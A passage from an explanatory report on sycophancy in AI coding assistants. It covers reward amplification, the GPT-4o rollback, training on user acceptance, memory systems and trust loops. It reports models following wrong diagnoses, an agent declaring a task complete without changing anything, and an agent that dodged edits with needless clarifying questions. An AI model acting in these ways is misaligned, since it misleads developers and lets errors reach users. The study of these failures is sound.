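In a further experiment, the researchers selected programs that a model had made worse by following a wrong diagnosis, then gave the model a new wrong diagnosis and a failing test in each of up to five more rounds. Models were no more likely to stop following the advice in later rounds than in earlier ones. When the researchers then removed the bad advice and let the models work alone for five rounds, most of the programs stayed broken. The experiment included only programs whose repair had already gone badly, so the result doesn't describe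 bugs in general. But it suggests that a developer who spots a mistaken diagnosis late should go back to the original code before trying again.

More capable models are not necessarily less deferential. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) describes a test outside coding that added misleading suggestions to exercises. Every model did worse, and models that were better at the exercises were only weakly better at resisting the suggestions. DeepSeek V3.2, one of the best performers without suggestions, became highly vulnerable when the suggestion came with a plausible argument. A developer who has seen an assistant solve hard problems may therefore have little reason to expect it to object to a bad suggestion.

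### How human ratings reward agreement

One likely source of deference is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this process, people compare a model's replies, and companies use the comparisons to train a reward model that predicts which replies people will prefer. Companies then train the main model to write replies that score well. If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, the reward model learns to score agreement highly.

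Coding models do seem to have a tendency to defer to users. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who analysed Anthropic's data on which replies people preferred. Human evaluators were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful.

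A small preference among raters can have a large effect on the model. In a common form of this training, developers penalise the model for moving far from its original behaviour. If agreeing earns δ more reward than objecting, and β is the strength of the penalty, then the ideal result of training is to multiply the odds of agreeing by

exp(δ / β)

Suppose a model initially agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4). When two replies are otherwise equally good, raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. A standard reward model would give the agreeable reply an advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β set to 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 7.4, so the model then agrees with mistaken users 65% of the time. Actual training combines many kinds of reward, and raters also favour correct answers, so real effects may be much smaller.

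Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) analyse this kind of amplification in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and note that the earlier evidence is mostly observational and doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of comparison data can remove the problem, because a rater's choice between two replies can't show whether the winner was better or just more agreeable. That seems overstated, since raters who check the facts would often choose differently.

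### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI finished the release on 25 April and began to reverse it three days later.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky.

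OpenAI's checks before the release failed. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. Sycophancy can make users like a model more, so a company that relies on their approval will have trouble noticing it.

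The episode establishes that OpenAI trained a model on users' approval, among other changes, and that the combined changes made the released model markedly more sycophantic. It doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment, and was writing about general conversation, not code.

### Training on what developers accept

Developers show whether they approve of a coding tool's suggestions by keeping or rejecting them, so the tool can collect this feedback without asking for it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in assistant, uses such feedback to train the model behind its line-completion feature, Tab, which handled more than 400 million requests a day in September 2025. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains that the company released new versions throughout the day, recorded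 which suggestions users accepted, and used the results to train the next version.

The post gives a simplified example of the reward. The model earns 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, loses 0.25 for one that the user rejects, and gets nothing if it stays silent. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated but follows the same idea. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

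This simplified reward doesn't depend on whether the code is correct. If the developer accepts `email.lower()`, the model gets 0.75 even though Ana can no longer log in. It loses 0.25 for a better suggestion that the developer didn't understand. Developers presumably accept correct code more often, so the reward still favours quality to the extent that they can recognise it in the moment.

Cursor trains its agent, Composer, in a similar way. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company can release an improved version every five hours. It also reports that this training made the agent's edits 2.28% more likely to remain in the codebase and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

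Both measures can reward deference when the developer is mistaken. Suppose Composer silently follows the developer's wrong diagnosis of the login problem. The edit may persist, and nobody complains at first. If Composer objects, the developer may immediately reply with irritation. According to Cursor's post, the agent usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Ana may not try to log in until the next day. Cursor has published no measurements of deference, so it is unknown whether its training has this effect.

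The same post describes how Composer, trained on user feedback, at one point learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward never penalised code it didn't write. It edited less and less until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. To a developer, the frequent questions would have looked like the opposite of over-compliance. Training on user feedback evidently doesn't produce deference automatically, and much depends on the details of the reward.

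Human approval is only one of the signals used to train coding models. For Composer 2.5, Cursor removed features from working programs, asked the model to rebuild them, and rewarded it when the programs passed their tests. Flattery doesn't help a model pass tests, so this kind of training should favour correct code over code that pleases the user.

Training on coding tasks may still encourage over-compliance if the request is always sensible and the right response is always to change the code. Jiang and colleagues point out that the usual tests for coding agents never reward leaving code alone, and Jaiswal and colleagues note that these tests rest on the assumption that the instructions are correct. A model trained mainly on such tasks would get little practice at objecting. This is a plausible explanation for both studies' results, but neither study tested it.

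### Whether deference grows with use

Training combines feedback from many people, so one developer's approval hardly changes the model they use. Cursor is exploring versions tailored to particular organisations, which would give each developer more influence. For now, if an assistant becomes more deferential towards a particular person, the cause is more likely to be the text it receives with each request, which can include the conversation so far and notes from earlier conversations.

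In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy using real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask a language model, sending an average of 90 queries each. Each student's messages formed one continuous conversation, which the researchers could later give to other models.

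The researchers then asked five models for advice about ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the person asking had done anything wrong. Without any earlier conversation, the models gave sycophantic replies between 30% and 73% of the time.

Adding a student's actual conversation raised the rate by 25 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 4 for GPT 4.1 Mini and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. A memory profile, a short description of the student drawn from the same conversation, had a larger effect on three of these models. It raised the rate by 45 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini, but made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout. Neither kind of context significantly changed the rate for GPT 5.1.

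Other results from the study count against the idea that the models learned to please people they had come to know. Invented conversations that contained nothing about the student raised the rate by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a long conversation alone may explain much of the increase. The memory profiles also came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which Jain and colleagues suspect mattered more than the conversation itself. The researchers compared replies with and without context, not replies from the first and second weeks, so the study can't show that deference rises steadily as people keep using a model.

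Memory can let one conversation affect another weeks later. A typical memory system picks out short notes from a conversation, stores them, and adds the relevant ones to later requests. In its account of the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI said that users' saved memories made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad increase.

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, tested three commercial memory systems with five models. They generated conversations in which a user expressed a misconception, and then asked the model a related question in a new conversation. They counted how often a model that had originally answered correctly switched to the user's wrong answer. For GPT-5.2, the results were:

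| Type of question | Full earlier conversation | Notes from a memory system |
|---|---|---|
| Science and medicine | 1.1% | 2.6% to 3.7% |
| Moral dilemmas | 5.7% | 18.1% to 41.2% |

The memory systems did more harm than the conversations they were summarising, apparently because they tended to record the user's claim and omit the assistant's correction. With one of them, Mem0, it made almost no difference whether the assistant had supported or criticised the misconception. If the user had admitted the mistake, however, the rate for moral questions fell from 42% to 7%. When Bensal and colleagues replaced Mem0's notes with summaries that covered both speakers, the rate fell from 41% to 13%, which supports their explanation.

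The same thing could happen in a coding project. In March, a developer tells the agent that the database holds only lower-case addresses, and the agent replies that some have capital letters. The memory system saves only the developer's statement. In June, the agent reads the note, assumes it is true, and writes the login fix that locks Ana out. Nobody pressures the agent in June, and the developer may not remember the original exchange.

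Calling this sycophancy may be misleading, since a model can follow a note simply because it treats the note as accurate. When the user's stored belief was correct, models that would otherwise have answered wrongly switched to the right answer on about 40% of the science questions and 72% to 87% of the moral ones. The small effect of misconceptions on science questions is also mildly reassuring for programmers, since most questions about code have a checkable answer too.

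*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects on factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 74% of them correctly without any memory, and 56% to 63% with a memory system, depending on which of seven it used. With the whole earlier conversation instead, it answered 62% correctly, so here the memory systems were not much worse than the conversation itself. For three of the systems, tested with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, about 60% of all errors happened when the system had found the relevant information but the model used it badly.

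Outdated notes also caused problems. When a user's preference had changed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed the old one 16% of the time with the full conversation and 41% of the time with Mem0. Software projects change constantly, so an agent that relies on old notes could follow decisions the developer has since reversed. But in some tests, memory made Qwen3-8B better at using preferences that still applied, and developers will not want to explain the same naming convention repeatedly.

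None of these studies follows coding sessions over months. Jain and colleagues collected real conversations, but only for two weeks, and tested the models on personal advice and politics. The memory benchmarks used invented conversations and included few questions that resemble programming. The closest evidence from coding is the refactoring study, in which agents that had stopped editing often started again within ten turns. To find out whether deference grows, researchers would have to give an agent the same mistaken requests early and late in its work with one developer, using the same version of the model both times. Otherwise, a model update might cause a change that seemed to come from the working relationship.

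## How trust and deference could reinforce each other

Developers may check a coding model's work less as they come to trust it, and the model may defer when it should object, but these tendencies don't necessarily make each other worse. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a conceptual paper about sycophancy, suggests how they could connect: repeated praise inflates a user's trust, the user relies on the AI more in uncertain situations, and their critical thinking weakens. A similar argument about coding assistants rests on six premises, some much better supported than others.

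### The six premises

1. Smooth experience raises trust. After twenty changes with no apparent problems, the developer expects the next one to work too.
2. Trust lowers checking. The developer reads fewer diffs and tries fewer changes by hand.
3. The model defers instead of objecting. When the developer wrongly blames `check_password` for the login problem, the assistant rewrites `check_password`.
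4. Deference raises trust or goes unnoticed. The developer either thinks better of the assistant for agreeing or sees nothing wrong.
5. Unchecked errors never return as evidence. Ana can't log in, but the developer never hears about it.
6. Disuse weakens verification skill. After months of light checking, the developer is worse at finding errors when they do look.

The least controversial of these claims is that developers trust an assistant more after it succeeds. *Vibe coding* (2025), a study of people who program mainly by conversing with an AI, describes a developer who accepted code with minimal inspection and trusted the AI more after further successes. Other people in the study still needed to review the changes before trusting them. More trust doesn't always lead to less checking, since deadlines and team rules also affect how much developers check.

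Models also show deference when detecting code smells, which are signs of poor design such as an overlong function. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) found that models changed their verdicts on identical code up to 72% of the time when the prompt hinted at an answer.

If trust leads developers to check less, and checking less leaves them with less evidence of errors, their trust can reinforce itself. This cycle is learned carelessness, and it doesn't require deference. Declining skill would strengthen it, because developers who are worse at finding errors also see fewer reasons to worry.

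The model's deference is part of this cycle only if it affects the developer's trust. It could do so by pleasing the developer, or by suppressing an objection that would have made them more careful. If it did neither, the developer's reduced checking and the model's excessive deference would still let more errors go uncaught together than either would alone, but neither would drive the other.

Together, the six premises don't make the loop mutual, because none of them implies that the model defers more when the developer trusts it more. Conversation history, memory and training on user feedback could each provide that link, but there is little evidence that they do so in coding.

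Trust could also increase deference in a simpler way, without any change in the model. Jaiswal and colleagues found that a wrong diagnosis misled models during repairs, but that the models mostly rejected it when asked about it. A wary developer might ask, "Is the password code really the problem?", while a trusting one might write, "Fix the password code." The same model could dispute the diagnosis when asked the question but accept it when given the instruction, so a developer who asks fewer questions as trust grows would also hear fewer objections.

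### How missed errors make an assistant look better

Suppose an assistant makes 100 changes a month and 10 of them are defective. The developer checks 80% of the changes, chosen at random, and finds the defect in 70% of the defective changes they check. On average, the developer checks eight of the defective changes, finds 5.6 defects and misses 4.4.

As trust grows, the developer checks only 30% of the changes. That covers three of the ten defective changes, so the developer finds 2.1 defects on average and 7.9 escape. If lack of practice then lowers the share of defects the developer catches when checking from 70% to 50%, the developer finds 1.5 and 8.5 escape.

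| | Changes checked | Share of defects a check finds | Defects found | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 70% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| After trust grows | 30% | 70% | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| After skill declines too | 30% | 50% | 1.5 | 8.5 |

The assistant hasn't changed, but the developer finds over 60% fewer defects than before and could easily conclude that the assistant has improved. Meanwhile, the number of defects that escape has risen by 80%, and it then rises a little more as the developer's skill declines.

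A developer who divides the defects they find by the number of changes they checked would get 7% both times and see no improvement. But once their skill declines, they find only 1.5 defects in 30 changes, or 5%, and the assistant seems to have improved even if they keep good records. To correct for this, the developer would need to know how many defects their checks miss, which they can't learn from those checks.

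Some unchecked errors come to light later, when customers complain, automated monitoring raises an alarm, or colleagues find old mistakes. Suppose the developer eventually learns of half the escaped defects and recognises them as the assistant's work. The developer would then know of 7.8 defects when checking 80% of changes and about 6 when checking 30%. Checking less would make the assistant seem 22% better, compared with over 60% better if no escaped defects came to light. If all of them did, the assistant would seem no better, although customers would still have suffered the errors.

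A real improvement in the assistant can also outweigh the decline in checking. If a new model halves the number of defective changes to five, a developer who checks only 30% of them lets about four defects escape, slightly fewer than the original 4.4. The software would then improve even as the developer checked less and trusted the assistant more. The loop could still be operating, but the developer would miss the further improvement that more checking would have brought.

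How far checking falls depends on how strongly the developer reacts to noticing fewer defects. A developer might cut checking from 80% to 70% to save time, notice fewer defects, and therefore cut another five percentage points. If each cut leads to another half as large, the cuts total 20 points and checking settles at 60%, so the feedback loop may do only limited harm. If each cut leads to one at least as large, checking falls to zero.

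### Whether deference raises trust

The link between deference and trust is the hardest part of the hypothesis to establish, and one experiment has tested it on a programming task. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues had 24 undergraduates repair two small machine-learning programs. One predicted who had a high income, and the other predicted wine quality. Each contained four planted mistakes, such as not correcting for one group having ten times as many examples as the other.

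The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. The researchers varied the order and which chatbot went with which program. Students first wrote down what they thought was wrong, which made them likely to ask about their own mistaken ideas. They then had 10 to 15 minutes to work with the chatbot.

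Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. A separate model with access to the solutions read each question and passed on a list of the student's misconceptions. One chatbot had instructions to validate the student's beliefs anyway, while the other had no such instructions and usually corrected the misconceptions.

Bo and colleagues scored each program on how well it identified the right cases without false alarms. Students using the less sycophantic chatbot closed, on average, 49% of the gap between the broken program's score and a fully repaired program's score. Students using the sycophantic chatbot closed about 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

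The students also rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program, before and after using the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot moved their wrong beliefs towards the truth, while the sycophantic one barely changed them. The number of correct beliefs didn't differ significantly between the two chatbots, so the effect was mainly on how confident the students were.

Students relied on both chatbots to a similar extent, but they spent 47% of their working time following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with 3% for the other. One student, who spent several exchanges debugging irrelevant code after the chatbot endorsed a wrong idea, explained, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

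Even so, the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. Bo and colleagues report that 71% of the students (17 of 24) did not notice the sycophancy. Of these, 12 noticed no difference between the chatbots and five noticed something unrelated to agreement, such as the formatting. The other seven described differences in agreeableness or in how readily the chatbot offered alternatives. On average, though, the students thought their program had improved more with the less sycophantic chatbot, and gave it more credit for suggesting alternative ideas.

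Deference therefore went largely unnoticed in this experiment. It did not raise trust, but it may have kept trust from falling after a poor result. One student thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because their own questions were uninformed. Similarly, a developer who blames their prompt for a failed repair learns nothing about the assistant from the failure.

Another student rejected a correct objection from the less sycophantic chatbot and later rated the chatbot unreliable because they still believed the objection was wrong. An assistant can therefore lose trust by objecting when the user most needs correction.

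The experiment probably overstates the difference between ordinary assistants, because the less sycophantic chatbot received a list of the student's misconceptions, which a normal assistant would have to detect itself. The sessions were short and the students were novices. Sycophancy seemed to do less damage to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often. If long use made people more vulnerable, one would expect the opposite, but 24 students are too few to settle the question.

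The best evidence that deference raises trust comes from research on personal advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. Those whose AI took their side expressed 6% to 8% more trust in its abilities and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

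These results don't transfer easily to coding. Someone told they were right to skip a wedding can't check that by running a test, as a developer often can with code. The alternative to agreement was also harsh. In the live conversations, the other AI had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", according to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Without a neutral AI for comparison, the experiments can't show whether agreement increased trust or condemnation reduced it.

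*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of one model, GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, while the default version had no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version ended up correct on 82% of questions, the default on 60% and the strongly sycophantic version on 9%.

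Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. Trust averaged 3.73 on a five-point scale for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the default. The sycophantic versions earned no more trust than the default, but the default was already quite agreeable. People seem to trust an assistant less when it objects more than they are used to, though the accuracy-first version may have lost some trust because of its tone.

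When answers can be checked, sycophancy may even reduce trust. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), people answered factual questions with either standard ChatGPT or a sycophantic version, and could then choose whether to keep using it. Those given the sycophantic version reported trusting it less and acted accordingly. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), an experiment with 224 people, found that agreement raised trust when the model's tone was neutral but lowered it when the model also paid compliments.

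Professional developers can become suspicious of an agreeable assistant too. For *Sharp Tools*, Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025) watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor's agent on 33 open issues in projects they already knew. Developers sometimes trusted the agent less because it so readily agreed with their latest prompt.

The claim that deference raises trust therefore looks weak for experienced developers. It is more plausible that deference goes unnoticed, especially when it takes the form of an edit. All of these experiments except the one with Cursor's agent were about what a chatbot wrote. When an agent silently rewrites `check_password`, the developer sees a finished task and no compliment that might arouse suspicion.

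### Why careful reasoning may not protect the user

Several mathematical models suggest that discounting agreement from an assistant known to be agreeable, as a sensible developer might, protects people less than one would expect. The models describe users who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence against prior beliefs.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) consider a user who forms a hypothesis *h\** from some initial evidence and tells it to an AI. An unbiased AI would reply with an example drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic AI instead draws one from the world as it would be if *h\** were true. The user doesn't know this and treats the example as independent evidence.

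Across many such users, the average probability of each hypothesis is the same after the exchange as before, so the AI has brought them no closer to the truth. But each user keeps receiving examples that fit their own guess and becomes more certain of it.

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and an AI then showed them another sequence that fitted the rule.

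| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a prepared list | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

GPT-5.1 without special instructions did about as badly as the version instructed to confirm people's guesses. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" would see 8, 10, 12, which fits the actual rule but doesn't help them discover it. The task was abstract and took about five minutes, so it provides little evidence about people with a real stake in the answer.

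Tests can mislead a developer in the same way. A test that stores Ben's address in lower case really does pass, and it supports the developer's belief in the fix. Trying the fix on a random sample of real accounts would be the equivalent of the random sequences, and the sample would soon include an account like Ana's.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a user who is unsure which of two claims is true. In each round, the user states an opinion and a chatbot replies with evidence. With probability π, the chatbot gives the evidence that best supports that opinion, even if it has to invent it. Otherwise, it reports a randomly chosen true fact.

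Each piece of evidence in the simulation shifts the user's odds by a factor of only 1.5, but an undecided user who sees twelve more pieces for a false claim than against it becomes over 99% sure of it. With an impartial chatbot, users almost never became that sure of a false claim within 100 rounds. This happened significantly more often when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were.

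Chandra and colleagues then tried limiting the chatbot to true facts and making the user fully aware that it might be sycophantic. Each remedy made false certainty rarer, but even both together did not eliminate it. A truthful chatbot could still mislead by reporting facts selectively. A coding assistant could do the same by reporting that ten tests had passed without adding that none of them covered an address stored with a capital letter.

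In both models, the chatbot is the user's only source of new evidence. A developer has others, including the program itself, so these results describe a risk for developers who stop looking at anything except the assistant's replies.

### The mutual-trust theorem

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) models how a group of people and an AI influence each other as they try to estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each takes a new measurement that is noisy but accurate on average. Each also hears what others believe and how sure they are, and combines this with their own measurements.

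The AI gives each person's reported confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means counting the other party's belief as much as one's own, 0.5 means counting it half as much, and anything above 1 means trusting the other party more than oneself.

The problem arises because the AI's belief already includes what people told it. When they hear their own opinion back, they mistake it for independent evidence and count it twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence, and they count the same opinion again.

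For one AI and *N* − 1 people, the theorem gives a threshold:

(*N* − 1) λ₁λ₂ = 1

Everyone's estimate eventually reaches the truth at or below the threshold. Above it, the group is certain to become ever more confident in a false value. With one developer and one assistant, *N* is 2 and the threshold is λ₁λ₂ = 1, so beliefs can lock in only if at least one party trusts the other more than itself.

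A simplified example shows why the product λ₁λ₂ matters. Suppose a developer starts with evidence worth 10 units, and each exchange returns λ₁λ₂ times the last amount added, which the developer counts as new evidence. If the product is 0.5, the exchanges add 5 units, then 2.5, then 1.25. The total approaches 20, so the developer becomes twice as sure as they should be, but new evidence can still change their mind. If the product is 1.2, the total passes 320 after ten exchanges and keeps growing. New evidence then makes little difference, because the old evidence has been multiplied more times.

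A model that defers to the developer roughly trusts the developer more than itself, so its λ₁ is above 1 on the question in dispute. A developer who believes the assistant's account of the database over the record on the screen has a λ₂ above 1. Both lapses occur, but the theorem applies only if they persist on the same question.

The threshold is much easier to cross with many people. For 100 users and one AI, the two weights need to average only slightly above 0.1. An AI that learns from all its users at once might lock in a shared mistake even if no individual trusts it much. But if the AI divides its attention among its users, each user gets a smaller weight as their number grows, which offsets the effect. Qiu and colleagues note that people also tend to discount individual opinions in large groups.

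The theorem fits coding only in part. Its double-counting resembles the memory problem, in which an assistant stores a developer's mistaken claim in March, such as that the database holds only lower-case addresses, and relies on it in June. If the assistant then repeats the claim, the developer may take this as confirmation. But the basic theorem assumes fixed levels of trust, while the loop hypothesis is about trust that grows. The theorem shows what happens to beliefs once trust is high enough, but not whether experience would raise it that far.

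The most obvious objection to applying the theorem to software is that tests provide evidence independent of both parties' opinions. The model already includes honest, independent measurements at every step, and above the threshold they are not enough. Each new measurement is averaged in with the rest, and its influence shrinks as false confidence grows. But a developer who watches Ana's login fail will probably believe the failure, rather than average it with the assistant's assurances, and trust the assistant less. That lowers λ₂ and can bring the product back below 1.

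This works only if the evidence is independent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an agent that took over a task from an earlier attempt and inherited a nearly complete checklist, although the earlier attempt had changed nothing in the project. The new agent ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete, also without changing anything. Its report agreed with the checklist, but both came from the same mistaken history. Looking at the project's files would have revealed the problem immediately.

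Beliefs can also stay wrong because users judge an AI by the wrong standard. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models people whose values change along with those of their AI assistants. In the model, how likely a person is to use the assistant depends only on how closely its picture of their values matches the values they hold. If that picture and the person's values drift together away from what their circumstances require, use remains high. The paper calls this a trust trap. The result follows directly from the assumption about use, and the paper concerns social values, not code. A developer would be in a similar trap if they rated the assistant by whether it shared their view of a login bug, and would escape by rating it on whether customers could log in.

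### What would show a loop

Evidence for a mutual loop between developers and assistants has to show that each side's behaviour changes the other's. Session logs showing that developers check less over several months would not be enough, because the same decline would appear if they were sensibly responding to a better model or becoming careless for reasons unrelated to the assistant's agreement.

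A convincing experiment would randomly assign developers to one of two assistants for several months. Both assistants would make the same planted errors at the same rate, but one would object to mistaken requests and the other would go along with them. Researchers would count how many planted errors each developer caught rather than rely on the developer's own impression. They would also keep the underlying model fixed and give both assistants the same mistaken requests at intervals, to see whether deference changed with the developer's behaviour.

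| Explanation | Checking with the deferential assistant | Deference towards developers who check less |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual loop | Falls faster than with the objecting assistant, and the gap widens | Rises |
| Deference affects developers, but not the reverse | Falls faster than with the objecting assistant | No change |
| Learned carelessness alone | Falls equally with both | No change |
| Parallel trends | Falls equally with both | Rises equally for all developers |

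A simpler link is that developers who trust the model may phrase their requests in ways that give it less to object to. Researchers would miss this if they only repeated the same requests. To detect it, they would need to compare how developers word their real prompts early and late in the study, then give both versions to the same model in fresh conversations.

Experiments of this length are feasible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or no AI. Participants with an AI discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks, and 84% of them completed every session. A similar design with developers could show whether deference gradually reduces checking. Because this design fixes each AI's manner in advance, it would need the repeated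 test requests to show whether reduced checking also increases deference.

### What could stop it

Visible failures interrupt this cycle most directly, because they reveal errors that the developer didn't check for. If the login fix locks out a hundred customers and their complaints reach the developer the same afternoon, the developer will probably trust the assistant less and check its work more. The effect is weaker for errors that take months to surface, such as a security flaw that nobody has exploited yet. Failures also don't reduce trust if the developer doesn't connect the complaints with the assistant's change, or blames their own prompt.

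An assistant that objects would interrupt the loop before the error reaches anyone. But users might trust it less, as people did with the more accurate version in Naveed and Fain's study. A company that trains its model on user approval might therefore unintentionally train it not to object. Training on whether programs pass their tests would counteract this. Qiu and colleagues mention both such independent sources of ability and human fact-checking as forces that could prevent lock-in, but they leave open how strong these forces are.

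Telling people about the problem probably helps less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label. The labels changed what people thought of the AI but not its effect on them. Chandra and colleagues' simulated users also remained vulnerable when they knew what the chatbot might be doing. A developer who knows that the assistant tends to agree still has to check whether it is right this time, which for the login fix means looking at the stored addresses.

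## What acceptance rates measure

The loop hypothesis is about how carefully developers check an assistant's code, but coding tools mostly record how much of the code developers keep. If developers start accepting more suggestions, they may be checking less, or the suggestions may have improved. The acceptance rate also depends on what researchers count and when they count it.

### Three ways to count

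The acceptance rate is the share of an assistant's suggestions that the developer accepts. Retention after editing is the share of accepted suggestions that are still in the file some time later, unchanged or nearly so. Survival into commits is the share of lines the assistant added to the project's files that remain when the developer commits the work.

Suppose the developer repairs Ana's login with a line-completion assistant. The assistant suggests 20 single lines, and the developer accepts ten. They rewrite two of these within ten minutes. Before committing, they delete another two that only helped with testing.

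| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 10 accepted out of 20 shown | 50% |
| Retention after ten minutes | 8 unchanged out of 10 accepted | 80% |
| Survival into commits | 6 committed out of 10 accepted | 60% |

If `email.lower()` is one of the six committed lines, it counts as a success on all three measures, even though it locks Ana out.

The acceptance rate also depends on whether it counts suggestions or lines. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) reports that developers at the company ZoomInfo accepted 33% of the suggestions from Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, but only 20% of the suggested lines. They must have accepted short suggestions more readily than long ones.

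### GitHub's studies of Copilot

Copilot began as a line-completion tool. GitHub's researchers wanted to know which usage data best matched how productive developers felt. In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) combined survey answers from 2,047 users with four weeks of their usage data. The average user saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504 of them (27%). Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 of the 504 were unchanged (48%), and 382 were unchanged or had only small edits (76%).

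The acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity better than any other usage measure, but the correlation was only 0.24, which explains about 6% of the variation between users. The share of accepted suggestions that were still unchanged after ten minutes did not correlate with perceived productivity. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that developers can benefit from adapting a rough suggestion. They also caution that people who feel more productive may not be, and mention an experiment in which Copilot had no measurable effect on how long tasks took.

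A year later, GitHub was using the acceptance rate as an indicator of productivity. *Sea Change in Software Development* (Dohmke, Iansiti and Richards, 2023) analysed data from 934,533 Copilot users, who accepted nearly 30% of suggestions on average. The rate rose over users' first months and was still rising after six. The paper interprets the rise as growing trust based on good results, although a footnote mentions continuing research into whether developers rely on the tool too much.

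The rise has other possible explanations. Developers may have learned when Copilot was useful, GitHub may have improved it, or people who disliked its suggestions may have stopped using it. The least active fifth of developers on GitHub also accepted a larger share of suggestions than the most active fifth (31.9% against 26.2%). Dohmke and colleagues take this to mean that less experienced developers benefit more. But those developers may have had simpler tasks or been less able to spot faulty suggestions.

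### Why a high rate is hard to interpret

Suppose 80% of an assistant's suggestions are correct. One developer reads every suggestion and accepts exactly the correct ones. Another accepts 80% of them at random without reading any. Both have an acceptance rate of 80%, but the second developer accepts about 16 wrong suggestions for every 100 offered.

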